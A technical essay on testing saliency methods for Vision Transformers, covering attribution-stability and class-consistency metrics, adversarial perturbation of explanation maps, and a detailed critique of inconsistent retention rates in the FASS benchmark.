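# Attribution stability and class consistency as tests of saliency methods on Vision Transformers

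## Vision Transformers, saliency maps and faithfulness

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or patch of an image by its importance to a model's output. People usually view it as a coloured overlay, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. A saliency method produces the map from a model, an image and usually a target class, which is the class whose score the map is meant to explain. The target class can differ from the class the model predicted. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the same method can give one map for "dog" and another for "cat".

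Researchers have no correct saliency map for a trained network, so they judge saliency methods by properties they can measure. Two common ones for Vision Transformers, a family of image classifiers, are attribution stability and class consistency. Attribution stability is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, and class consistency is how well a map fits the target class. Each has several competing formulas. The goal, though, is a faithful map, meaning one that reflects what the model uses to produce its output. Inferring faithfulness from a good score requires an argument that depends on how these networks compute.

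### One image through a ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They changed the transformer, an architecture from machine translation and language modelling, as little as possible. ViT splits an image into a sequence of patches and processes them the way a language model processes words.

In the name ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the Base size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix E turns these into a vector, which in the Base size also happens to have 768 entries. This vector is a patch token. The network puts one extra vector in front of the sequence, the class token, whose starting value is learned and is the same for every image. It then adds a learned position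 vector to every token, since nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; \dots;\; x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

These 197 tokens pass through twelve layers, each with two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size. MSA is multi-head self-attention. For every token, the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all 197 tokens and turns the results into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The output for token i is the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. Each layer of ViT-Base does this in twelve parallel "heads" with separate learned parameters. The MLP, a small network with 3,072 hidden units,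 works on each token separately, so information passes between positions only through attention. The terms after the plus signs are the residual connections, which keep each token's existing value so that each step adds to it.

After the last layer the network normalises the class token, giving a vector y, and ignores the patch tokens. A linear head computes one number per class,

$$F_c(x) = w_c \cdot y + b_c$$

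These numbers are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. There are a thousand logits for the usual ImageNet classes. Some ViTs average the patch tokens instead of using a class token, but in either case every class score comes from the same summary vector.

### What a late token holds

At the input, token i holds patch i and its position. After one attention step, it also holds a mixture of values from the whole image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far this mixing reaches by computing the distance from each patch to the others, weighted by attention and averaged over 5,000 examples. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global ones.

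Residual connections, however, help each token retain information about its own patch. When Raghu and colleagues compared tokens in the final block with the input patches, each token was still most similar to the patch at its own position. Tokens from the edge of the image also resembled other edge positions. A different experiment, in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), suggests much more thorough mixing. Single patch tokens from the last layer classified 75.75% of validation images correctly on average, and the best patch position reached 80.16%. The paper concludes that the last layer mixes tokens until all contain roughly the same information. The two results are compatible if a late token carries the class of the image as well as traces of its own patch, but then "roughly the same" overstates how similar the tokens are.

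A saliency map that draws a late-layer score for token i over patch i therefore assumes that the token still represents that patch, which may not be true.

The assumption fails worst for a small group of tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, mainly in the 40-layer version of DINOv2, a ViT that learns from images without labels. Most output patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers lay mostly in uniform background, on patches nearly identical to their neighbours. Linear models fitted to the tokens recovered the position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Outliers were more useful for classifying images. One random outlier token gave 79.1% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft, against 17.1% for one random ordinary token, although the gap on ImageNet was small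 (69.0% against 65.8%).

They interpreted this to mean that the model finds patches with little information of their own and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. To fix this, they trained models with a few extra input tokens, called registers, which the model can use for storage and discards at the end. The outliers vanished from the patch tokens, and the attention maps looked clean.

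Later work has revised most of this account, but not the basic observation. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of one layer. They could move an outlier to any patch, or to an added token outside the image, by copying the activations of such neurons there. Switching the neurons off reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore needs the outlier, but not at that particular patch, so a bright spot over the sky in a saliency map may be unrelated to the sky.

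Outliers also occur in smaller models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiments and found outliers in several models below 300 million parameters, although the 2023 analysis of DINOv2 had suggested that only very large models have them. They also found bright artefacts in attention maps where the token had no unusual norm, so the two phenomena need separate names. In Swin and PVT, transformers that process the image in windows or at several resolutions, the outliers held different kinds of information. Baxevanakis and colleagues regard the underlying cause as an open question.

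It is even more doubtful that registers make attention maps trustworthy. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) restricted the last attention step to the patch tokens in DINOv2 models with registers. The resulting summary of the image nearly matched the normal one in the two smaller models (21 and 86 million parameters), but not in the two larger ones. For one image in the largest model, the patch-based output and the full output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so the clean attention map over the patches described a contribution unrelated to the result. The findings for the smaller models are reassuring for models the size of ViT-B/16, though they cover only one training recipe.

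In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found that registers removed the high norms but left the background bias in place. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final token and the class token. The top patch fell inside the box around the annotated object in 42.7% of images for an ordinary ViT, 41.5% for a ViT with registers, and 68.4% for a ResNet, a convolutional network. They also masked patches in the input of a ViT-B/16. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy, whereas masking the least similar ones reduced it sharply.

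Their explanation is "lazy aggregation", in which training with one label per image lets the network spread information about the object into the many background tokens. This hypothesis has some support. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the share of top patches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but it also cut accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the intervention changed more than the location of the information. The masking result is more useful for saliency because it shows that patches whose final tokens most resemble the image summary can be patches whose pixels are hardly needed for classification.

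### The saliency methods

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks thirteen saliency methods on ViTs and convolutional networks. Most of the formulas below follow its notation. The target class is c, and $F_c(x)$ is its logit.

The oldest approach takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each input pixel:

$$M(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

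A high score means that a tiny change in that pixel would change the logit a lot. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, and SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients instead follows a straight line from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the real image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$M(x) = (x - x')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

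Its scores sum to $F_c(x) - F_c(x')$, the difference in logit between image and baseline. All these methods take a target class.

A linear model shows that the gradient method and Integrated Gradients measure different things. If the logit is a weighted sum of pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient method gives pixel i the score $|w_i|$, which is how strongly the logit responds to a change in that pixel. Integrated Gradients gives it $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the pixel's baseline value, which is how much the pixel contributes to the logit relative to the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero from Integrated Gradients however large its weight, so the two scores can differ without either being wrong.

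Grad-CAM works on an inner layer. In a ViT-B/16 one can arrange the 196 patch tokens of a late layer as a 14 by 14 grid, which gives 768 small feature maps $A^k$, one for each entry of the token vector. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$M(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

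The method takes a target class, which affects the map through the weights. It comes from convolutional networks, where a feature at a given position has a more direct route to the logit than in a ViT. In a ViT with a class token, the implementer must take the patch tokens from before the last attention step, because those that leave the last layer never reach the head and so have a gradient of exactly zero. The map shows late tokens, so the problem of what those tokens hold also affects the map.

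Attention rollout uses no gradients. It averages the attention weights of each layer over the heads into a matrix $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the results through the layers:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The class token's row of the final matrix gives one score per patch. Rollout takes no target class and doesn't use the weights of the linear head, so an image gets the same map for "dog" as for "cat". It also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. Other attention-based methods, such as Transformer-MM, include a target class by using gradients of the chosen logit.

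Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, down to the input. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the rules are conservative: in every layer the contributions sum to the logit. Early versions for transformers had special rules for the attention blocks only and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, belongs to this family and is specific to transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives a compact form that closely follows it,

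$$M(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x F_c(x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the tilde marks a gradient with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation steps. It takes a target class, because the backward pass has to start from some logit. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout and AttnLRP were available for only one of the seven ViT variants, the plain ViT-B/16, because the others lack a class token with attention over the whole image.

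Masking methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records how far the target class's score falls at each position. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. LIME cuts the image into segments, switches random subsets of them off, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which segments are on; the coefficients are the saliency scores. All three take a target class. Their results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline.

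### Faithfulness and plausibility

Language processing researchers distinguished explanations that accurately reflect a model from explanations that look right to people before ViT researchers did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Its example of an explanation that is plausible but not necessarily faithful comes from a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, which can give excellent reasons for a decision with no guarantee that they played a part in it.

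Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) made the idea more exact for ViTs in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They require that pixels with higher scores influence the prediction more, and that a larger gap in score between two groups of pixels correspond to a larger gap in influence. To measure influence, they replaced a group of pixels with the mean value of the image and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. The toy model above shows that there are other ways to measure what a model uses, and a map can do well on one measure and badly on another.

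Suppose a ViT has learned from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass, and its "cow" logit depends mostly on the grass. Replacing the grass with sand makes the logit collapse, while painting out the cow barely changes it. If one saliency method highlights the grass and another highlights the cow, only the first map is faithful to the model. Most people would still prefer the second, which is more plausible because it marks where the cow is.

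Without the experiment, the viewer can't tell whether the map reflects what the model uses. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out the possible cases in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. A map on the cow can come from a sound model and an accurate method, or from a flawed model and a method that hides the flaw. A map on the meadow can come from a flawed model and an accurate method, or from a sound model and an inaccurate method. Someone who judges the map by how plausible it looks reaches the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases, when the model is sound and the method is accurate. The most serious error is to trust a flawed model because its map is reassuring, since that is when a person most needs an accurate explanation.

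### Necessary and sufficient

Whether stability and class consistency are evidence of faithfulness splits into two questions with separate answers.

A good score is necessary for faithfulness if every faithful map has one, so a single faithful map with a poor score refutes the claim. Two almost identical images can get the same prediction through different computations, although one would expect the model to use the same parts of both. If the model switches from one cue to another between the two images, a faithful map has to change too. A similar problem arises when the target class changes. All logits come from the same vector y, and two related classes may draw on much the same evidence. If they do, a faithful method should give them similar maps.

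A good stability or class consistency score is sufficient for faithfulness only if every map with such a score is faithful, so a single unfaithful map with a good score would show that it isn't. Neither definition involves what the model uses. Stability compares one map with another, and class consistency compares a map with a class label, an annotated object or other maps.

Even if both answers are no, among the methods people use, those with better scores might still tend to be more faithful. Testing this weaker, correlational claim requires an independent measure of faithfulness, obtained by changing the image or the model and observing the effect on the output, and such measures can also be wrong.

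## How attribution stability is measured

Researchers measure attribution stability by computing a saliency map for an image, changing the image slightly, computing a second map and reporting how much the two differ. Published formulas differ in which changes they use, how they compare the maps, and how they treat changes that also alter the model's prediction. These choices affect the scores enough to change the rankings of models and saliency methods.

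### The largest change nearby

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, which looks for the small change to the image that moves the map furthest in proportion to its own size. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, give the formula, which for a saliency map M(x) is

$$L(x) = \sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

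The perturbation δ is an array of changes to the pixels, and the double bars denote the norm (length) of an array. Only perturbations with a norm of at most ε count. Max-Sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches the same neighbourhood but takes the absolute change in the map:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|$$

Lower values of the local Lipschitz estimate and Max-Sensitivity both mean more stable maps, but the two measures can reach their maximum at different perturbations. Suppose a perturbation of norm 0.1 changes the map by 2, and another of norm 0.5 changes it by 3. The local Lipschitz estimate is 2/0.1 = 20, from the smaller perturbation, while Max-Sensitivity is 3, from the larger one.

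Relative stability measures divide by a proportional change instead. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, include such measures in a benchmark for tabular data. Relative input stability is

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where x′ is now a nearby input, the inner fractions work entry by entry, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. The maximum covers only neighbours that receive the same predicted label as x. Relative representation stability puts the change in a hidden layer in the denominator instead of the change in the input, and relative output stability puts the change in the logits there.

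These denominators matter when a model processes two nearly identical images differently, because a faithful map must then change too. Max-Sensitivity counts all of that change as instability. Relative representation stability divides the change in the map by the change in the model's internal representation, which is fairer, but the result depends on which layer the researcher chooses.

The entry-by-entry division is a problem for images because many saliency maps contain exact zeros. Grad-CAM, for instance, sets negative values to zero. The numerator then contains 0/0, or a nonzero change divided by zero. Software can add a small constant to avoid this, but the constant may dominate the score.

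### Offsets, units and outliers

Max-Sensitivity values are hard to compare between saliency methods because the methods produce numbers on different scales. Suppose a perturbation changes a four-patch map from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 3, 0, 0), which switches the top patch. The difference, (2, −2, 0, 0), has norm √8 ≈ 2.83, and the original map has norm √10 ≈ 3.16, so the map has changed by 0.89 of its original norm.

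If we add 10 to every entry of both maps, their difference stays the same, but the norm of the first map, now (13, 11, 10, 10), rises to 22.1, and the relative change falls to 0.13. The addition doesn't change the model or the ranking of patches within each map, so the top patch still differs between the two maps.

| First map | Second map | Norm of the difference | Divided by norm of first map | Same ratio after min-max scaling |
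|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (13, 11, 10, 10) | (11, 13, 10, 10) | 2.83 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| (30, 10, 0, 0) | (10, 30, 0, 0) | 28.28 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0, 30) | (1, 3, 0, 0, 30) | 2.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An implementation of Max-Sensitivity can divide by the norm of the first map, by the norm of the image, or by nothing. Dividing by the norm of the image stops the offset from affecting the result, because the image is the same in the first two rows. The result still depends on the units of the map. In the third row every attribution score is ten times as large, and so is the result. A method with small raw scores would look stable for that reason alone, so a published Max-Sensitivity value is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

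Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest entry of a map and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. This removes both the offset and the units, as the last column shows, but it also removes information. If (3, 1, 0, 0) shrinks to (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0), the two maps are identical after scaling. With Integrated Gradients, whose scores sum to a difference in logits, that tenfold drop would mean that most of the evidence had gone. In a map with positive and negative scores, scaling also moves the zero point, so a patch that contributed nothing ends up with a positive value.

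The last row adds a fifth patch with a score of 30 in both maps. Scaling makes no difference here, because the bright patch sets both the range and the norm. The same switch between the two other patches now counts for a tenth as much. Darcet and colleagues found that ViTs have outlier tokens, and a method that makes one of these tokens very bright in every map can get a good stability score however much the rest of the map changes.

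### Similarity, rank and overlap

Instead of a norm, many studies use a similarity score, for which higher means more stable. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. For two maps with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ₁₂, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{12}+c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2}$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ stabilise the division. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar scale both maps to between 0 and 1, compute the index in an 11 by 11 pixel window around each position, and average the results.

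Spearman correlation ranks the entries of each map and correlates the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 when the two maps have the same order, about 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Top-k overlap compares only the k highest entries of each map, usually with the Jaccard index, which is the number of entries in both top-k sets divided by the number in at least one.

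For the four-patch example, SSIM over the whole scaled map is about 0.34, and Spearman correlation is 0.78 if tied entries share a rank. The overlap between the top k patches is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The same pair of maps can therefore appear completely unstable or perfectly stable, depending on the comparison. All of these values are valid, but SSIM measures whether the pattern is similar, Spearman correlation measures whether the order is similar, and the overlap measures whether the same patches rank highest.

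SSIM approaches 1 wherever both maps are nearly flat and their means agree, because the variances and covariance are then close to zero and the constants dominate the index. With c₂ = 0.0009, the value that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use, this happens when the standard deviation within a window is well below 0.03. Min-max scaling leaves a map with a few extreme pixels almost flat everywhere else, so the map can score well on SSIM even when its extreme pixels move.

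### What random perturbations miss

The local Lipschitz estimate and Max-Sensitivity are defined by the worst perturbation in a neighbourhood. Trying a few perturbations at random gives only a lower bound, which can be very loose. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Suppose the saliency map responds to changes in just one direction in that space. A random perturbation of norm ε has a component of about ε/√150,528, or ε/388, in this direction. The largest component among a thousand random draws would typically still be less than 1% of ε. Real maps respond to many directions, so the gap is smaller in practice, but drawing more samples closes it slowly.

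An adversarial search uses gradients to find image perturbations that change the saliency map a lot, rather than sampling them at random. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that such a search could find small image changes that greatly alter saliency maps. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues steered maps towards a chosen target while the prediction stayed the same. Their work also led to attempts to make maps more stable by smoothing the model or the saliency method.

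Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, ran a search of this kind on several vision transformers that they had trained on medical images. They took the set P of the k most important features in the original map and looked for a perturbed image x* that minimised

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in P} M(x^*)_i + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x^*, f(x))$$

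The sum pushes down the scores of the features that were originally most important. The second term, the classification loss for the original prediction, discourages changes to the class. Each search ran for up to 100 steps and could change no pixel value by more than 2/255. The program kept only images for which the model still predicted the original class. They attacked 100 images per saliency method and compared the result with three ordinary corruptions of the whole test set.

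Two saliency methods took part on the transformers: AttnLRP, and LibraGrad, a gradient method adapted to transformers. Besides SSIM, Repetto and colleagues used their own agreement score ρ. It averages each map over 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, rescales it to sum to one, and subtracts the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, from 1. A small shift in position therefore costs less. For the plain ViT on photographs of skin lesions, they found:

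| Change to the image | Model accuracy | AttnLRP, SSIM | AttnLRP, ρ | LibraGrad, SSIM | LibraGrad, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | 0.95 (100 images) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Lower contrast | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Speckle noise | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

AttnLRP is more stable on SSIM in every row, but LibraGrad is more stable on ρ in the three rows with ordinary corruptions. Under those corruptions, AttnLRP would suit a user who wants the bright region to stay roughly in place, and LibraGrad would suit one who compares pixel by pixel.

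For AttnLRP, JPEG compression did more damage than the adversarial search. This doesn't show that natural noise is more damaging in general, because the search could change each pixel value by at most two steps out of 255, while the corruptions had no such limit. The search also targeted the scores of the top features rather than SSIM. A stronger or differently aimed attack might have done more damage, so a failed attack is weak evidence of stability.

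The rows also differ in accuracy. The ViT had an accuracy of 0.93 on the uncorrupted test set, and JPEG compression and speckle noise lowered it by 13 and 14 points, so at least that share of its predictions must have changed. Repetto and colleagues excluded changed predictions from the adversarial search but describe no such rule for the corruptions, although they conclude that maps shift "despite unchanged predictions". That conclusion is best supported for lower contrast, where accuracy hardly changed.

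### The prediction filter

If a perturbation turns a "dog" prediction into "cat", the two maps explain different classes, and a change in the map may be correct. The Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS) that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published in April 2026 excludes such cases. For a perturbation τ and a set of images D, it keeps

$$D_\tau = \{(x_i, \tau(x_i)) : \arg\max_c F_c(x_i) = \arg\max_c F_c(\tau(x_i)),\ x_i \in D\}$$

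The benchmark scores a pair only if the same class has the highest logit before and after perturbation. It reports the share of pairs that meet this condition, called the retention rate, alongside stability.

The relative stability measures already had this condition. The comparison table in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS) nevertheless marks OpenXAI as lacking it. The table gives a tick to Quantus, a widely used toolkit, although according to a note under the table, Quantus assumes unchanged predictions without filtering for them. FASS adds the retention rate as a separate result and a wider range of perturbations than small random noise.

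The filter is useful but crude, because it checks only whether the top class stays the same. If a model's confidence in "dog" falls from 95% to 40% and "dog" remains the top class, the pair passes, although the model has lost much of its evidence and a faithful map might well look different. The filter can also remove a pair when the model scores two classes almost equally and a tiny change in the logits switches the top class. The model's computation has barely changed in that case, and one would expect the map for a fixed target class to stay the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a confidence threshold as a possible extension. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that the current notion of robust attributions largely ignores differences in the model's outputs, and they propose a new definition of similar inputs. Relative output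 stability also addresses this problem by using the size of the change in the logits instead of a yes-or-no rule.

Because of filtering, the stability scores of different models also cover different sets of images. Under rotation, FASS kept 35.7% of ImageNet pairs for ViT-B/16 and 68.3% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. The ViT's score therefore covers only images on which its prediction was unusually robust. A fair comparison of models would use only the images that pass the filter for all of them.

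### The FASS scores

FASS has five perturbations, each at one strength: rotation by 15 degrees, a horizontal shift of 20 pixels, an increase in brightness by half, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and JPEG compression at quality 40. It covers ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks on ImageNet, on COCO (everyday scenes with several objects) and on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). The overall score is the plain average of SSIM, Spearman correlation and top-100 overlap. Since Spearman correlation ρₛ can be negative, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar first rescale it to (ρₛ + 1)/2. Their ImageNet results, averaged over models and perturbations, are:

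| Method | SSIM | Rescaled Spearman | Top-100 overlap | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and samples random points between the baseline and the image. Grad-CAM ranks first in every column and for all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

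The middle column is easy to misread because the rescaling gives two unrelated maps a score of 0.5. Integrated Gradients' 0.603 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21, and LIME's 0.582 to 0.16. The order of the pixels is mostly different after the perturbation, and only Grad-CAM, at 0.93, keeps it. These results don't support Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's statement that these methods largely preserve the order of importance and mainly lose agreement on the top features.

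The overlap column also depends heavily on k, the number of top entries compared, which is 100 here. Each map has 150,528 entries, one per pixel and colour channel, so the top 100 make up only 0.07% of them. One ViT-B/16 patch covers 768 entries, so the top 100 could all fit in a corner of a single patch. An overlap of 0.314 means that the two maps share about 48 of their top 100 entries, and 0.060 means they share about 11. If k were large enough to cover a few patches, Grad-CAM's bright region might be much more stable.

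LIME is also at a disadvantage because its masks are random, so two runs on the same image can differ, and because it segments each image anew, so the segment borders move when the pixels change. Its score of 0.332 therefore mixes sampling noise, new segments and changes in importance. Without a score for two runs on the same image, we can't tell how much of LIME's instability comes from sampling noise rather than the perturbation.

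### Retention rates that cannot be right

The average retention rates by perturbation and by dataset contradict each other. By perturbation, the averages were 30.9% for rotation, 34.5% for noise, 1.0% for JPEG, 0.8% for brightness and 0.1% for translation. By dataset, they were 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10. The highest rates for any model and dataset were 88.1% for rotation, 94.4% for noise, 11.7% for JPEG, 9.0% for brightness and 0.6% for translation. Even a dataset that reached all five maxima would average 40.8%, below the 63.3% given for ImageNet.

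The per-model retention rates in the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* explain most of the discrepancy. On ImageNet, the four models average 55.3% for rotation and 71.2% for noise, which gives a mean of 63.3%. The other three perturbations each retained less than 0.1% and seem to have been left out of the calculation. With all five included, ImageNet retention is about 25%. The average for rotation is too low, apparently because the four ImageNet values were counted as zero. Adding the eight values for CIFAR-10 and COCO and dividing by twelve gives exactly 30.9%, whereas the average with the real ImageNet values is 49.3%.

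The rates below 0.1% are suspiciously low. Replacing each ImageNet photograph with a random one from the same set would preserve the predicted class in at least 0.1% of cases on average, because there are only a thousand classes. With COCO's 80 outputs, the figure would be at least 1.25%. A shift of 20 pixels apparently preserved the prediction less often than swapping the photograph would. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute the low rates to the black border that the shift leaves. But the ViT kept its ImageNet prediction in 35.7% of cases after rotation, which also leaves black corners and moves pixels at the middle of an edge by about 29 pixels. A fault in the image processing seems more likely than such extreme fragility, although a perturbation that pushed every prediction towards a few other classes could have the same effect.

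These rates also conflict with the claim that the smallest retained set has 553 pairs, because less than 0.1% of 40,000 ImageNet images is fewer than 40. The main finding, that the prediction changes in up to 99% of pairs without the filter, is based on the same three perturbations.

The stability scores are inconsistent as well. In the main text, Grad-CAM's ImageNet score ranges from 0.790 for the worst model to 0.829 for the best, but the table gives an average of 0.722, which is below the worst model's score. The supplement's values average 0.81. The workshop version by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar contains the same tables. Gajjar's web page on *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives overall means of 0.718 for Grad-CAM and 0.509 for Integrated Gradients, which match the supplement but not the table.

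For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the last layer of each model with a new one that has 80 outputs, and they state that they did no fine-tuning on the individual datasets. The new layer would then have random weights, and its "predicted class" would be unrelated to what is in the picture. The ResNet-50 kept its COCO prediction under rotation in 88.1% of cases, compared with 58.8% on ImageNet, where its last layer is trained. A random layer that favours the same output for most images could produce this pattern. The COCO scores may still describe how gradients behave, but they can't describe explanations of a working classifier.

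What remains usable is mainly rotation and noise on ImageNet. For ViT-B/16 the supplement gives these scores:

| Perturbation | Retained | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 35.7% | 0.762 | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.400 |
| Noise | 73.0% | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.626 | 0.570 |

The methods rank in the same order as before, but Grad-CAM leads Integrated Gradients by 0.265 under rotation and only 0.054 under noise.

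### Moving the map back

The large gap under rotation may come from how FASS compares maps. It computes one map for the original image and another for the rotated image, then compares them pixel by pixel. Its description acknowledges that geometric changes break the alignment between the two maps but includes no step that rotates the second map back.

Suppose a method marks a bird's head with a bright spot 15 pixels wide. If the image is shifted by 20 pixels, the spot should move with the head. When it does, the old and new spots share no pixels, so the top-100 overlap is zero. A method that left the spot where it was, now beside the head, would get a perfect score. Rotating the image by 15 degrees has the same effect away from the centre, because a point 80 pixels out moves by 21 pixels.

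Blurry maps lose less measured stability than sharp ones after a small move, because a broad bright area still overlaps with itself. Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for ViT-B/16 and 7 by 7 for the ResNet, and enlarges it smoothly to the full image. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid filters out local changes. Part of Grad-CAM's lead under rotation therefore probably comes from its low resolution. This can't be the whole explanation, since on the three convolutional networks Grad-CAM also beats Integrated Gradients by 0.24 to 0.28 under noise, where nothing moves. For the ViT, it could account for most of the gap.

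It is also unclear how FASS computes Grad-CAM on the ViT. FASS applies it to the final transformer block. If that means the block's output, where the patch tokens have zero gradient, the map could not come from the usual calculation over patches.

Realignment means applying the inverse rotation or shift to the second map, then comparing the area that both images contain. Even an excellent method would not score perfectly on a ViT after this correction, because some of the remaining change in the map would reflect a real change in the computation. A shift of 16 pixels moves the contents of each patch intact to the next position, where the model adds a different position vector. A shift of 20 pixels also cuts the picture into different patches, so the model receives different tokens.

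### COSE and the demand for change

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, had already combined realignment with a prediction filter three years before FASS. Their consistency score is the average SSIM over pairs with an unchanged prediction. For a photometric change h, such as lower contrast, it compares the maps directly. For a geometric change g, such as a flip, it first reverses the change:

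$$\text{SSIM}\big(M(x),\, M(h(x))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{SSIM}\big(M(x),\, g^{-1}(M(g(x)))\big)$$

They also used the pairs that a filter would throw away. Their sensitivity score is the average of 1 − SSIM over pairs for which the prediction changed, so it is high if the map changed as well. It includes pairs in which the image stays the same and the model differs, with earlier checkpoints from training in place of the final model. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

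$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%$$

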